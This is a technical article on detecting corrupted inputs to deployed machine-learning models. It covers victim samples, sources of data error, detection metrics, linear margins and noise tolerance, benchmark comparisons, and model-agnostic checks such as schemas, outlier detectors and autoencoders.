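# Detecting corrupted inputs to a deployed model: which ones change its prediction, and how to flag them

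## What is a corrupted query, and what must an online check decide?

After a machine-learning model is trained and deployed, people and programs send it new inputs, called queries, and act on its predictions. Some queries are corrupted, for example because a clerk mistypes a digit, a sensor fails, an upstream program changes a column's units, or an applicant lies. The corruption changes some predictions and leaves many as they were. An online check is a program that runs alongside the model on each query as it arrives, and either lets the prediction through or flags it for a person to review.

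Suppose a lender's form has a field for yearly income in thousands of dollars. An applicant who earns $60,000 a year wants to borrow $150,000, but the clerk copies the monthly figure from a payslip and types 5 instead of 60. The lender uses a simple model that approves any loan up to four times yearly income. With the correct entry, the limit is $240,000 and the model returns "approve". With the typed entry, the limit is $20,000 and the model returns "refuse". If the applicant would have repaid, the lender has lost a good customer because of an error in one field, and nothing in the model's output reveals the error.

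An inference query, or query for short, is an input x sent to a trained model for a prediction. The downstream model f is the model that the check protects, and f(x) is its prediction. The clean version x* is what the query would have been without corruption, in this case the same application with 60 in the income field. A query is corrupted when x ≠ x*. The true label y is the right answer, which for the lender is whether the applicant would repay. In deployment, the check can use only x and f(x). Nobody observes x*, and y becomes known years later or never, since a refused applicant gets no chance to repay.

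### Three possible targets

The same slip (60 typed as 5) on different loans produces every case possible with two answers. The last three columns correspond, in order, to three conditions that a check might try to detect: f(x) ≠ f(x*); f(x*) = y and f(x) ≠ y; and f(x) ≠ y.

| Query | Loan; would the applicant repay? | f(x*) | f(x) | Prediction changed | Corruption caused an error | Prediction wrong |
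|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, right | $150,000; yes | approve | approve | no | no | no |
| Clean, wrong (natural error) | $150,000; no | approve | approve | no | no | yes |
| Corrupted, right | $15,000; yes | approve | approve | no | no | no |
| Corrupted, wrong (victim sample) | $150,000; yes | approve | refuse | yes | yes | yes |
| Corrupted, right by luck | $150,000; no | approve | refuse | yes | no | no |
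| Corrupted, wrong either way | $300,000; yes | refuse | refuse | no | no | yes |

A natural error is a wrong prediction on an uncorrupted query. Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas (*Picket*, 2020) call a corrupted query a victim sample if the model gets it wrong but would have got the clean version right. A tolerated corruption is one that leaves the prediction unchanged, whether that prediction is right or wrong.

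The targets call for different remedies. The clerk can fix a victim sample by finding the payslip and retyping the figure, and the model then returns the right answer. Retyping doesn't fix a natural error, because the form was correct and the model was wrong. Liu and colleagues leave these cases to whoever analyses and improves the model. A lender who wants fewer bad decisions will care about every wrong prediction, whatever its cause, but a check for that target has to find the model's own errors as well as those caused by corrupted data, which is a larger job.

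The refusal that is right by luck is the awkward case. The applicant would have defaulted, the model would have approved the loan on the correct form, and the clerk's slip prevented the loss. A check that looks for changed predictions should flag this query. A check that looks for victim samples should not, and if it does, the clerk will correct the form and the lender will lose the money. *Picket* is a little loose on this point. Liu and colleagues define a victim sample as above and then restate their goal as detecting f(x) ≠ f(x*). The two conditions agree wherever the model is right on the clean version, and the authors build their detectors' training data from such points only, so the slippage does no harm there. Live queries carry no such guarantee. (With more than two classes there is one further case, in which a corruption turns one wrong answer into a different wrong answer.)

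Researchers who study deliberate attacks have had to answer nearly the same question. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts definitions of a successful attack by what they compare the new prediction with. The prediction-change definition compares it with the prediction on the original input, which is the condition f(x) ≠ f(x*). *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) notes that the original prediction may have been wrong and the new one right. The corrupted-instance definition compares the new prediction with the true label of the original input, which is the condition f(x) ≠ y. The error-region definition compares it with the true label of the altered input.

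Diochnos and colleagues favour the error-region definition because only it guarantees that the model misclassifies the input it receives. It gives an odd result for entry errors. Somebody who really earned $5,000 a year and borrowed $150,000 would very probably default, so "refuse" is the right answer to the form as typed, and by this definition the clerk's slip did no harm. But the lender is deciding about the applicant, not the form, so y here is always the label of the clean version. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) also points out that labels for altered inputs are usually unavailable, so nobody can measure the error-region condition. The definitions coincide if the model is right on the original and the alteration is too slight to change the true label, as with invisible changes to a photograph but not a twelvefold cut in income.

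Ordinary data cleaning has a simpler target than any of these. *Ensembling LLM-Induced Decision Trees for Explainable and Robust Error Detection* (2025) formally defines the task as marking the cells of a table that are in error, judged against a clean copy. The definition does not include a model f. The $15,000 application and the $150,000 application are equally faulty by that standard, although only one of them gets a different prediction.

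### Where corruption comes from

Most damage is banal. Chandler, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *CURED*, a web demonstrator that damages tables on purpose and then repairs them, multiply a number by 10 to imitate a wrong unit and turn an h into a j because the keys are neighbours. Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues (2026), in *A Catalog of Data Errors*, define 35 types of error and warning sign in database tables, with examples from an imaginary personnel file:

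- some salaries are in dollars where the column should hold euros;
- a typist enters "Ssara" for "Sara", and scanning software turns "Müller" into "Moller";
- part of a surname with an apostrophe lands in the hire-date field (a misfielded value);
- the number 12 345 678 901 fills a compulsory tax field for someone who never supplied a tax number (a disguised missing value);
- slightly inaccurate time clocks make computed pay wander by several tens of dollars.

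In *JENGA*, Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann name bugs in preprocessing code and unexpected changes in outside data sources as frequent causes of errors in the data on which models make predictions.

These examples describe what happens to a value. Liu and colleagues instead classify noise as random, systematic or adversarial according to which records it affects. Random noise is independent of the data. For example, a clerk might confuse month and year once in a thousand forms, regardless of the applicant. In experiments, Liu and colleagues simulate random noise by adding a normally distributed amount to a number, or by replacing a category with another from the same column.

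Systematic noise depends on values in the record, so it repeats. If one branch of the lender prints a form that asks for monthly instead of annual income, every application from that branch has the same twelvefold error. *MechDetect* (Jung, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of dependence, using a toy table of heroes and the number of quests each has completed. The number might be missing whenever the hero's name begins with P, so that the error depends on another column, or whenever the number exceeds five, so that the error depends on the missing value itself. High earners who leave the income field blank create the second pattern.

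Adversarial noise is an error that someone deliberately introduces into a query to get a false prediction, usually from a particular model. *Towards Identifying Intent of Data Errors* (Abdelmaksoud, Rieck and Abedjan, 2025) mentions an inflated income on a loan application. With the invented lender, an applicant who earns $60,000 and wants to borrow $300,000 need only write 75 instead of 60 to raise the ceiling to the amount of the loan. If this applicant would default, the honest form would have led to a correct refusal, and the altered form is a victim sample. Abdelmaksoud and colleagues warn against inferring intent from the size of an error or from its effect. A few hundred extra dollars may be a typo or a deliberate attempt to cross a threshold, while a wildly wrong figure may come from an applicant who misunderstood the field.

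Liu and colleagues also test a category called common errors, which consists of numbers ten times too large or too small, single wrong characters in text, and missing values that preprocessing fails to catch, such as 99999 in a numeric field. This category overlaps with the others. A wrong unit, for example, can be random noise if one clerk makes a mistake, or systematic noise if a whole branch has the wrong form.

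### One query at a time

US mortgage lenders report their applications every year under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), and the official rules for checking those files show what a check can't detect from a single record. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which receives the files, calls its checks "edits". In CFPB's *2021 Edit Specifications*, validity edits test whether a field holds a permitted value, such as a telephone number in the right format. Quality edits test whether a field or combination of fields has an expected value. An earlier rule book, *2013 HMDA Edits* (2012), gives a reported income of $9 thousand or less as an example of an entry to review, and the clerk's 5 would trigger that rule. A program could apply many of these tests to a single application. Macro quality edits test the file as a whole, so a single application can't trigger them. One, for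 example, flags a file if multifamily loans make up more than 10% of its entries.

Many errors can be detected only by comparing rows. A placeholder tax number stands out if it occurs four hundred times, but according to Bhadauria and colleagues, it can be extremely difficult or even impossible to find if it occurs once or a few times and fits the column's distribution. They also point to rules linking columns, such as one department code for each department name. A single bad record can break such a rule, but detecting the violation requires comparing that record with others.

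Diagnosing the source of the damage takes even more data. The MechDetect algorithm takes a whole table and a list of its damaged cells, trains classifiers to predict where the damage falls, and infers from how well they do whether the errors depend on the data. Jung and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 89% on 101 datasets with artificially missing values, when the classifiers could learn from the undamaged table. A check on a single application has no table to train on. A week's applications would make the branch with the wrong form obvious, but one application from that branch would only show a low income.

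An online check also has less time. Under CFPB's *2026 FIG (Filing Instructions Guide)*, lenders file the data for 2026 in 2027 and must address every edit before they can submit, so an employee has time to look up the payslip. An online check must decide before anyone acts on the prediction, often while the applicant or another program waits, and it cannot wait for y. Liu and colleagues doubt whether the data-validation tools now in industrial pipelines, which apply user-written rules to batches, can support checks on single queries at all.

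An online check has no batch of current queries, but it can use statistics from the training data, and its designers can spend days beforehand preparing other models for it to consult. With the training statistics, it can detect that an income of 5 is unusual even if that query arrives alone. This preparation cannot supply x*, so the check can only estimate whether the prediction changed.

### Counting hits and false alarms

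Because the check only estimates, it will miss some victim samples and flag some queries that the model predicted correctly. Suppose 1,000 queries reach the lender's check, and a later audit finds 100 victim samples and 900 queries that the model predicted correctly, including some that were corrupted.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim samples | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
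| Correctly predicted queries | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of victim samples that the check flags, here 80/100 (80%). The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of correctly predicted queries that it flags, here 90/900 (10%). Precision is the share of flagged queries that are victim samples, here 80/170 (47%), and it falls as victim samples become rarer even if the check stays the same. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.59 here and is high only when both are high. Accuracy is of little use because a check that never flagged anything would be right on 900 of the 1,000 queries, more than the 890 this check gets right.

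The table has no row for natural errors, and Liu and colleagues also leave them out, computing F1 only over victim samples and correctly classified queries. In live use, the check will flag some natural errors, and whether those flags count as hits or false alarms depends on the operator's chosen target.

Most checks give each query a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one against the other. The area under this curve, AUROC, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen victim sample scores higher than a randomly chosen correctly predicted query, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Because AUROC includes thresholds that no operator would use, a check with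 a high AUROC can still raise too many alarms at the threshold in use.

It also matters what a reported rate measures. Chandler and colleagues report that the cleaning method in CURED finds a median of about 65% of damaged cells, with a median false-positive rate of about 0.7%. These rates are per cell and measure how well the method detects damage, not wrong predictions. If false alarms occurred independently in each cell, between 6% and 7% of clean applications with ten fields would have at least one.

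## Why do some corruptions flip a prediction while others do not?

The clerk who types 5 instead of 60 makes the same mistake on every form, but it changes the lender's decision only when it moves the applicant's score across the approval threshold. Suppose the score is four times yearly income minus the loan, both in thousands of dollars, and the model approves if the score is zero or more. The slip lowers the income by 55 and therefore lowers each score by 220. The score for the $150,000 loan drops from 90 to −130, so the model now refuses it. The score for the $15,000 loan drops from 225 to 5, so the model still approves it. The score for a $300,000 loan drops from −60 to −280, so the model refuses it both times.

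### The margin of a linear model

The lender's rule is a linear model, which means that its score is a weighted sum of the features:

s(x) = w·x + b

Here w contains one weight per feature, w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight, and b is a constant. The model predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The margin is how far the score lies from zero, |s(x)|. If corruption adds a change δ to the clean version x*, the new score is

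s(x* + δ) = s(x*) + w·δ

The prediction flips if w·δ has the opposite sign to s(x*) and is larger than the margin.

Take two features with weights w = (2, 0.1), b = 0 and x* = (1, 1). The clean score is 2.1.

| Change to x* | Score | Prediction flips? | Confidence in the predicted class | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | – | 89% | 1.05 |
| Feature 2 by −5 | 1.6 | no | 83% | 0.80 |
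| Feature 1 by −1.1 | −0.1 | yes | 52% | 0.05 |
| Feature 1 by −5 | −7.9 | yes | 99.96% | 3.95 |

The confidence figures come from the logistic formula 1/(1 + e^−|s|), a common way to turn a linear score s into a probability. The decision boundary is the set of points where the score is zero. An input's straight-line distance to it is |s|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w (here √(2² + 0.1²), or about 2.00).

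An error of 5 in feature 2 has no effect on the prediction, while an error of only 1.1 in feature 1 flips it. An error of 5 in feature 1 also flips the prediction, and makes the model more confident in the wrong answer than it was in the right one.

A model's noise tolerance at a given input is how much corruption, and in which features, it can withstand before its prediction changes. For a linear model with an error in one feature, the tolerance is the margin divided by the size of that feature's weight. Here the margin is 2.1 and the weights are 2 and 0.1, so the tolerance is 1.05 for feature 1 and 21 for feature 2. This limit applies only to errors that move the score toward zero. Raising feature 1 by 5 increases the score to 12.1, and no increase in that feature can flip the prediction. Errors in different features add up. Lowering feature 1 by 1 leaves a score of 0.1 and lowering feature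 2 by 2 leaves 1.9, but doing both gives −0.1, which flips the prediction.

A small weight reduces the effect of an error but doesn't eliminate it. If an upstream program writes −999 into feature 2 to mark a missing value, the score becomes −97.9. For errors of ordinary size, though, the change in score depends mainly on the weights. *QuAIL* (2026), a paper on training models with corrupted tables, describes the same pattern across many standard algorithms, where small errors in critical features can change predictions disproportionately, while larger errors in less informative features may do little harm.

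### Random noise and worst-case noise

Suppose that instead of one bad entry, every feature receives independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The change in score, w·δ, is then also normally distributed, with standard deviation σ‖w‖. For a positive clean score s, the probability of a flip is

Φ(−s/(σ‖w‖))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In the example, this gives about 2% for σ = 0.5, 15% for σ = 1 and 36% for σ = 3. The probability never reaches 50%, however large the noise, because half of all draws push the score further from zero. A deliberate attacker doesn't waste effort in this way. A change of length 1.05 straight towards the boundary is enough to flip the prediction every time.

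The gap between random and deliberate changes widens with the number of features, d. If v is a random direction of length 1, its squared components add up to 1, so its squared component along any fixed direction, including that of w, averages 1/d. A step of length t along v therefore changes the score by roughly t‖w‖/√d, compared with t‖w‖ for the same step along w. To reach the boundary, the random step has to be about √d times as long as the worst-case one. More exactly, if d is large, half of all random lines through x* meet the boundary within about 1.5√d times the shortest distance. √d is only about 3 for a form with ten numeric fields, but about 400 for the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection.

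*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) established a relation of this kind for linear classifiers, and *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended it to nonlinear ones, whose boundaries curve. The linear argument nearly holds if the boundary curves gently, because a small stretch of it is then almost flat. But random noise has to travel √d times as far as worst-case noise to reach the boundary, so the boundary has to stay nearly flat over that longer distance.

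To state this precisely, they define the curvature κ as 1/R, where R is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary, on either side, at its most sharply bent point. They also consider a mixture of chance and malice, in which chance picks m directions out of d and an attacker finds the shortest flipping change that uses only those directions. Let D be the ordinary worst-case distance to the boundary and D_m the length of that restricted change. If κD is at most 0.2m/(ζ₂d) for every competing class near enough to matter, then with high probability

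0.875·√ζ₁·√(d/m)·D ≤ D_m ≤ 1.45·√ζ₂·√(d/m)·D

The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and on the accepted failure probability. In the setting plotted in the paper, both lie between 0.8 and 1.3 when m is at least 250. For a single random direction (m = 1), the band around √d is much wider.

Setting m = d gives the worst case. At intermediate values of m, the model is less robust than it is to pure noise. An attacker who can use only 1% of the directions, picked at random, needs a change just ten times the worst-case length, which can still be invisible in a photograph.

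Fawzi and colleagues checked the √(d/m) rule on four pairings of image network and dataset, using 1,000 images for each. The average measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted distance for m from d down to d/100. Two-dimensional slices of the boundaries looked nearly flat except where several classes met, but they didn't measure the curvature κ, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The theorem requires smooth boundaries, so it doesn't cover decision trees.

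*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the analysis to correlated noise and to sparse noise, which changes few features. A typo in a form is sparse because it changes one coordinate. In a linear model, the √d protection against such an error is available only if the weight is spread evenly across features. Each weight is then ‖w‖/√d, and an error in a single feature must be √d times the worst-case distance to flip the prediction. In the two-feature example, nearly all the weight is on feature 1, so the shortest flipping error in that feature and the shortest flipping change of any kind are both 1.05 to two decimals. An accidental error in a heavily weighted field can therefore do as much damage as an attack of the same size.

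### Redundant features, thresholds and categories

If the data contain the same information more than once, a model can protect against an error in one copy by spreading its weight across the copies. Suppose two columns both record feature 1, perhaps from a payslip and a tax return, and the model gives each a weight of 1 instead of giving one column a weight of 2. The clean score is still 2.1, but an error of −1.1 in one copy now lowers it only to 1.0, and the tolerance for an error in either copy doubles to 2.1. This protection disappears if a program computes both columns from the clerk's entry, because a mistake in that entry changes both columns and has its full effect on the score.

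A decision tree compares a feature with a threshold at each branch, and the input's path through the branches determines the output. An error can therefore change the output only if it moves a feature across a threshold. Suppose a tree splits income at $20,000 and at $40,000. An error that turns $60,000 into $41,000 changes nothing, but one that turns $41,000 into $39,000 sends the applicant down another branch. Entering $19,000, $5,000 or $0 gives the same result, because no threshold lies below $20,000. In a linear model, by contrast, a larger error in the harmful direction always does more harm. Boosted trees, such as those built by the widely used program XGBoost, add up the outputs of many small trees, so their scores move in many steps and stop moving beyond the outermost threshold.

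Errors in categorical inputs often have no sensible measure of size. Suppose a linear model adds 0.8 to the score for "employed", adds 0.5 for "self-employed" and subtracts 1.5 for "unemployed", and an employed applicant has a total score of 1. Changing the entry to "self-employed" lowers the score to 0.7 and leaves the prediction unchanged. Changing it to "unemployed" lowers the score to -1.3, which is below the threshold of zero, and flips the prediction. A misspelling that did not appear in the training data may contribute zero, a common convention, which lowers the score to 0.2 and leaves the prediction unchanged.

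Measures of data quality, like the data-cleaning task described earlier, do not take the model into account. *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022) defines the accuracy of a categorical column as the share of entries that match the truth, so either wrong employment status counts as one mismatch. For numeric columns, it divides the average distance from the truth by the column's mean. The paper also uses −1 for a missing age, which a linear model treats as an age slightly below zero, while a tree sends it down the same branches as the youngest applicants.

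### Tolerance at the clean version and at the query

The robustness radius condenses tolerance into one number. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, a different group from the one that built Picket, define it as

R(f, x) = max{η : f(y) = f(x) for every y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ η}

The radius is the largest distance within which no change to the input alters the prediction. Its value depends on how one measures distance. With straight-line distance, the radius of a linear model is |s|/‖w‖, or 1.05 at x* in the example. Liu, Chen and colleagues instead use the largest change in any single feature, which gives a radius of 1, since lowering both features by 1 brings the score exactly to zero.

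The radius is a worst-case guarantee. Corruption within it can't flip the prediction, but corruption beyond it may or may not. For example, lowering feature 2 by 5 is a change almost five times the radius, yet it doesn't flip the prediction. In tabular data, where an error usually affects only one or two columns, the radius can be much smaller than the error needed to flip the prediction.

A more serious difficulty for an online check is that the outcome depends on the margin at the clean input x*, and the check has only the query x. In the example, the clean input is 1.05 from the boundary. After the narrow flip, the query is 0.05 from the boundary, so it can reasonably be flagged as suspicious based on distance. After the large error in feature 1, the distance is 3.95, which makes the worst mistake in the table appear to be the most secure prediction. The query (−4, 1) might also be someone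 else's clean record, for which a score of −7.9 is right. The model's score is the same in both cases, so a check needs other evidence, such as how unusual a value of −4 is given the other entries.

Measurements on image classifiers agree with this picture. Liu, Chen and colleagues estimated average radii for a small network that reads handwritten digits, using ten images of each kind:

| Kind of input | Average estimated radius |
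|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 0.0227 |
| Misclassified without tampering | 0.0056 |
| Altered by one step of size 0.1 | 0.0091 |
| Altered by one step of size 0.05 | 0.0066 |
| Altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.0020 |
| Altered by the HopSkipJump attack | 0.0009 |

Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump search for the smallest change that flips the prediction, so they stop just across the boundary, where the radius is tiny. The one-step attack moves by a preset amount, and a larger step leaves the image further inside the wrong region. On a network that classifies small colour photographs with about 74% accuracy, images altered in one step had radii almost indistinguishable from those of correctly classified images. A clerk's twelvefold error in income is more like the one-step attack than the careful searches, because its size doesn't depend on where the boundary is.

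### The same corruption in different models

Tolerance to corruption also varies between models, and for one model between kinds of corruption, as Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé (2026) show in *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs*. They used smartphone photographs of maize from small Kenyan farms, taken for an insurance scheme. They compared ExpertNet, one of their networks, which decides whether a damaged crop suffers from drought or weeds, with a general classifier built on the same image network, MobileNetV3. They added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 to the rescaled images to imitate a poor camera sensor, and blurred the images and shifted their brightness and contrast to imitate field conditions. The table gives the F1 for drought.

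| Model | Clean | Sensor noise | Blur and lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertNet | 0.893 | 0.570 | 0.868 |
| General classifier | 0.877 | 0.802 | 0.734 |

The two models are nearly equal on clean images, but ExpertNet is far worse under sensor noise and clearly better under blur and changed lighting. Its training may explain the better results, since its training images included blurred and recoloured ones. But they also included some with the same noise that ruined its drought diagnoses, at a rate of 10%, and evidently that wasn't enough to protect it. The noise had much less effect on ExpertNet's F1 for weeds, which fell from 0.971 to 0.920. Weeds account for about four in five damaged crops in the data, so the noise did most of its harm to the rarer class, drought. The comparison rests on one dataset and one training run per model, and the networks take images of slightly different sizes,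 but it still shows that one number can't describe a model's robustness to different corruptions.

Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) make a broader comparison using sensor readings. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, they tested models that estimate a quantity from indirect measurements, such as heart rate from a wristband's sensors. They simulated ten faults, including constant offsets, drift, spikes and a sensor stuck at one value, at 20 severities and in one channel at a time. The models output numbers, so there are no flips to count. Instead, the paper reports the average error under faults divided by the error on clean data, where 1 means no loss of accuracy.

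| Model | Average, nine datasets | Battery charge | Chemical plant | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1.28 | 2.16 | 1.01 | 1.30 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1.39 | 3.67 | 1.01 | 1.27 |
| PatchTSMixer (neural) | 1.40 | 2.61 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| xLSTM-Mixer (neural) | 1.53 | 5.55 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| TST (neural) | 1.72 | 3.76 | 1.01 | 1.82 |
| ModernTCN (neural) | 2.11 | 9.20 | 1.06 | 2.19 |

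XGBoost's performance fell least on average, and it did best of the tested models on spikes and random noise. This would be expected if the size of an error stops mattering once the value passes the last threshold, but Brandt and colleagues didn't isolate that mechanism. The chemical plant has 33 input channels and the battery only 7, which is consistent with redundant channels protecting the prediction. It is also consistent with most of the 33 channels mattering little, so that an average over all of them hides the few that matter a lot.

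ModernTCN was the most accurate model on clean data, but its error grew the most under faults in relative terms. On heart rate, its average error under faults was still only 5.3 beats per minute, against 12.4 for XGBoost, because it started from a much lower error. A model whose error grows proportionally more under corruption can therefore still be the better one to use. A model can also have a severe weakness to a particular fault even if its average error rises little. On tyre temperature, XGBoost's error rose by only 19% on average, but at the lowest severity at least one fault in one channel made it no better than always predicting the training mean.

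Another benchmark, *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025), appears to contradict the good result for trees. It tested 24 models on 12 ordinary tables, replacing features at test time with the column's training mean or most common category. On two-class tasks with a fifth of the features replaced, XGBoost lost 7.6% of its accuracy and CatBoost 3.5%. A plain neural network lost 2.4%, and NODE, a neural network modelled on trees, lost 0.9%. ModernNCA, which compares each query with similar training records, lost the most, at 16.1%. Here too, a model that lost little accuracy wasn't necessarily accurate. At this level of damage, NODE ranked 23rd of the 24 models in accuracy and CatBoost ranked first.

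The two benchmarks differ in many ways that could affect how well a model tolerates corruption. Brandt and colleagues damaged one channel at a time, often slightly, and gave their trees a series of readings over time from each channel, with a lot of repetition. Cheng and colleagues erased whole features, often several at once, from tables where the remaining features may not supply the missing information. Neither set of results justifies a general claim that trees are more or less tolerant than neural networks.

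Cheng and colleagues also found that the loss grew with the combined correlation between the replaced features and the target. The correlation between these two quantities was 0.74, which leaves almost half of the variation in losses unexplained. In *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile*, Maurino (2026) tested 14 classifiers on two datasets and found that features' correlations with the target don't always predict the damage. The errors were in the training data, so his results aren't directly comparable. But the linear model gives a reason to expect exceptions at prediction time too, because tolerance depends on a feature's weight, and a feature that correlates strongly with the target can have a small weight if another column carries the same information.

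*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) provides the sharpest contrast. It altered loan records from the LCLD collection to fool one model at a time, and gave the same altered records to several models. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model receiving the records | Clean records | Records altered to fool RLN | Records altered to fool STG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN (neural) | 68.1 | 0.0 | 58.0 |
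| STG (neural) | 66.0 | 63.7 | 52.6 |
| Random forest | 64.6 | 7.8 | 55.4 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | 11.8 | 58.5 |
| TabPFNv2 (pretrained on many tables) | 59.6 | 19.9 | 52.1 |

The altered records that reduced RLN's accuracy to zero also caused the random forest and XGBoost to fail, but lowered STG's accuracy by barely two points. STG learns to ignore some features, so perhaps the attack relied on features that STG doesn't use, though accuracy figures alone can't confirm this. These are worst-case alterations, and typing errors would rarely produce such a clear difference between models. But every model received the same rows, so a check based only on the data would have to give the same warning for STG as for RLN.

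## Can a check that ignores the model be enough?

A model-agnostic check uses only the data, so its result doesn't depend on which model receives the query. Such checks range from one-line rules to neural networks, and they differ in which corruptions they can detect.

### Rules, outliers and unfamiliar inputs

A schema sets rules for each column of a table, such as its type, its permitted values and whether it may be empty. TensorFlow Data Validation, an open-source library from Google, compares the statistics of new data with a schema and lists the anomalies. A developer then decides whether to fix the data or, if the anomaly is a natural change such as a new valid category, update the schema (TensorFlow, 2018). *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) reports that hundreds of Google's product teams use a system of this kind on several petabytes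 of data a day.

Amazon's equivalent is Deequ, and the company's commercial service Glue Data Quality is built on it, according to AWS's *Test data quality at scale with Deequ*. In *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018) call Deequ's rules "unit tests" for data, after the small tests programmers write for code. In their example, a video service requires every log entry to have a customer number, a start time earlier than its end time, and a priority of "hi" or "lo". These rules can be checked one record at a time, unlike Deequ's rules that limit a column's mean or forbid duplicates.

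A rule of this kind tests whether a value is permitted, but not whether it is true. Schelter and colleagues give the example of a red product with "blue" in its colour field. The entry passes because blue is a valid colour, while "XL" would fail. The clerk's income of 5 passes for the same reason, since some people do earn $5,000 a year. The lender could set a minimum of 10, but then the rule would also flag every applicant who really earns less than $10,000.

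An outlier detector replaces the fixed limit with a score for how unusual a record is. An isolation forest computes this score with many random trees. Each tree takes a small sample of training records and splits it at random values of random features until each record is alone. A record far from the rest usually ends up alone after fewer splits than one in a dense group. The detector sends each query down all the trees and converts its average depth h into a score, 2^(−h/c), where c is the average depth expected for a sample of that size (about 10.2 for 256 records). A query with an average depth of 4 scores 0.76, and one with an average depth of 12 scores 0.44.

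An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. After training on ordinary records, it rebuilds similar queries well and strange ones badly, so the discrepancy between a query and its rebuilt version can serve as a suspicion score. Suppose income tax is always a quarter of income, and a simple autoencoder compresses the pair into one number, its position along that line. If the clerk types 5 instead of 60 but enters the tax of 15 correctly, the query (5, 15) is rebuilt as about (8.2, 2.1), a discrepancy of 13.3. A correct record of (5, 1.25) is rebuilt unchanged. A range rule on income would have flagged both or neither. But most of the discrepancy is in the tax field, which was right, so the score shows that the two fields are inconsistent but not which one is wrong. The loss-only detector that Liu and colleagues tested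 with Picket closely resembles this method.

Neural network researchers usually speak of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means finding inputs unlike the training data. Some OOD detectors examine only the input, but many also read the network's internal activity or its output scores. OOD detection is model-agnostic because researchers judge a detector by how well it separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, whether or not the network gets them right. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) want to reserve the term for detectors that examine only the input. They argue that if a detector also reads the network, nobody can tell whether an alarm comes from strange data or from the network misreading ordinary data.

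### The ideal rule

The following rule is a derivation from the definitions of x, x* and f, not an experimental finding. A check that wants to find changed predictions should rank queries by the probability that the prediction changed, given everything in the query:

risk(x) = P(f(x*) ≠ f(x) | x)

It is the sum of the probabilities P(x* = v | x) over all clean values v for which f(v) differs from f(x).

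Suppose an application for a $150,000 loan records an income of $400,000, and the only plausible error is an extra zero. Among 100,000 applicants, 2,000 earn $40,000 and 30 earn $400,000, and clerks add a zero to one form in a hundred. About 20 of the forms recording $400,000 then come from people who earn $40,000, and about 30 come from people who earn $400,000, so the recorded income has a 0.4 chance of being ten times too large. Model A, the lender's usual rule, approves loans up to four times income, while model B approves them only up to three times income.

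| Possible true income | Probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000, as recorded | 0.6 | approve | approve |
| $40,000 | 0.4 | approve | refuse |
| Risk of a changed prediction | | 0 | 0.4 |

Both models receive the same record and return "approve", but whether to flag the record depends on the model. If 100 such applications arrive, a check that flags them all sends 100 to a reviewer for no benefit under model A, while under model B it finds 40 decisions that the slip changed. A check that flags none of them is ideal for model A but misses all 40 for model B. A check that ignores the model must treat both cases the same way, so it can't be right for both, however well it estimates the 0.4.

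That estimate is still useful, because a prediction can't change unless the input did. The probability of corruption, P(x* ≠ x | x), is therefore an upper limit on the risk for any model. If it is 0.001, the check can let the query through without using f. If it is 0.4, the risk could be anything from 0 to 0.4, and narrowing that range requires f.

The data still matters when the model is known. The formula needs the probabilities of the possible clean values, which depend on what people earn and what typing errors clerks make. Someone who had model B but didn't know how often clerks add a zero couldn't distinguish a risk of 0.4 from one of 0.004. In practice nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so every real check approximates them.

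### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

The formula gives a risk of 0 to a query that is certainly clean, even if the model gets it wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) instead targets all wrong predictions. It defines a model's scope as the inputs the model gets right, and calls all other inputs out-of-model-scope (OMS). A perfect monitor rejects every OMS input and no others. A different network has a different scope and so needs a different monitor, even for the same task and training data.

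Their first objection to the OOD target is that nobody can say where the training distribution ends. They brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-34 network. It was 0.937 on the original images (brightness factor 1), 0.804 at factor 2, 0.552 at factor 3 and 0.379 at factor 4. Accuracy falls gradually, so any limit on familiar brightness is the experimenter's choice.

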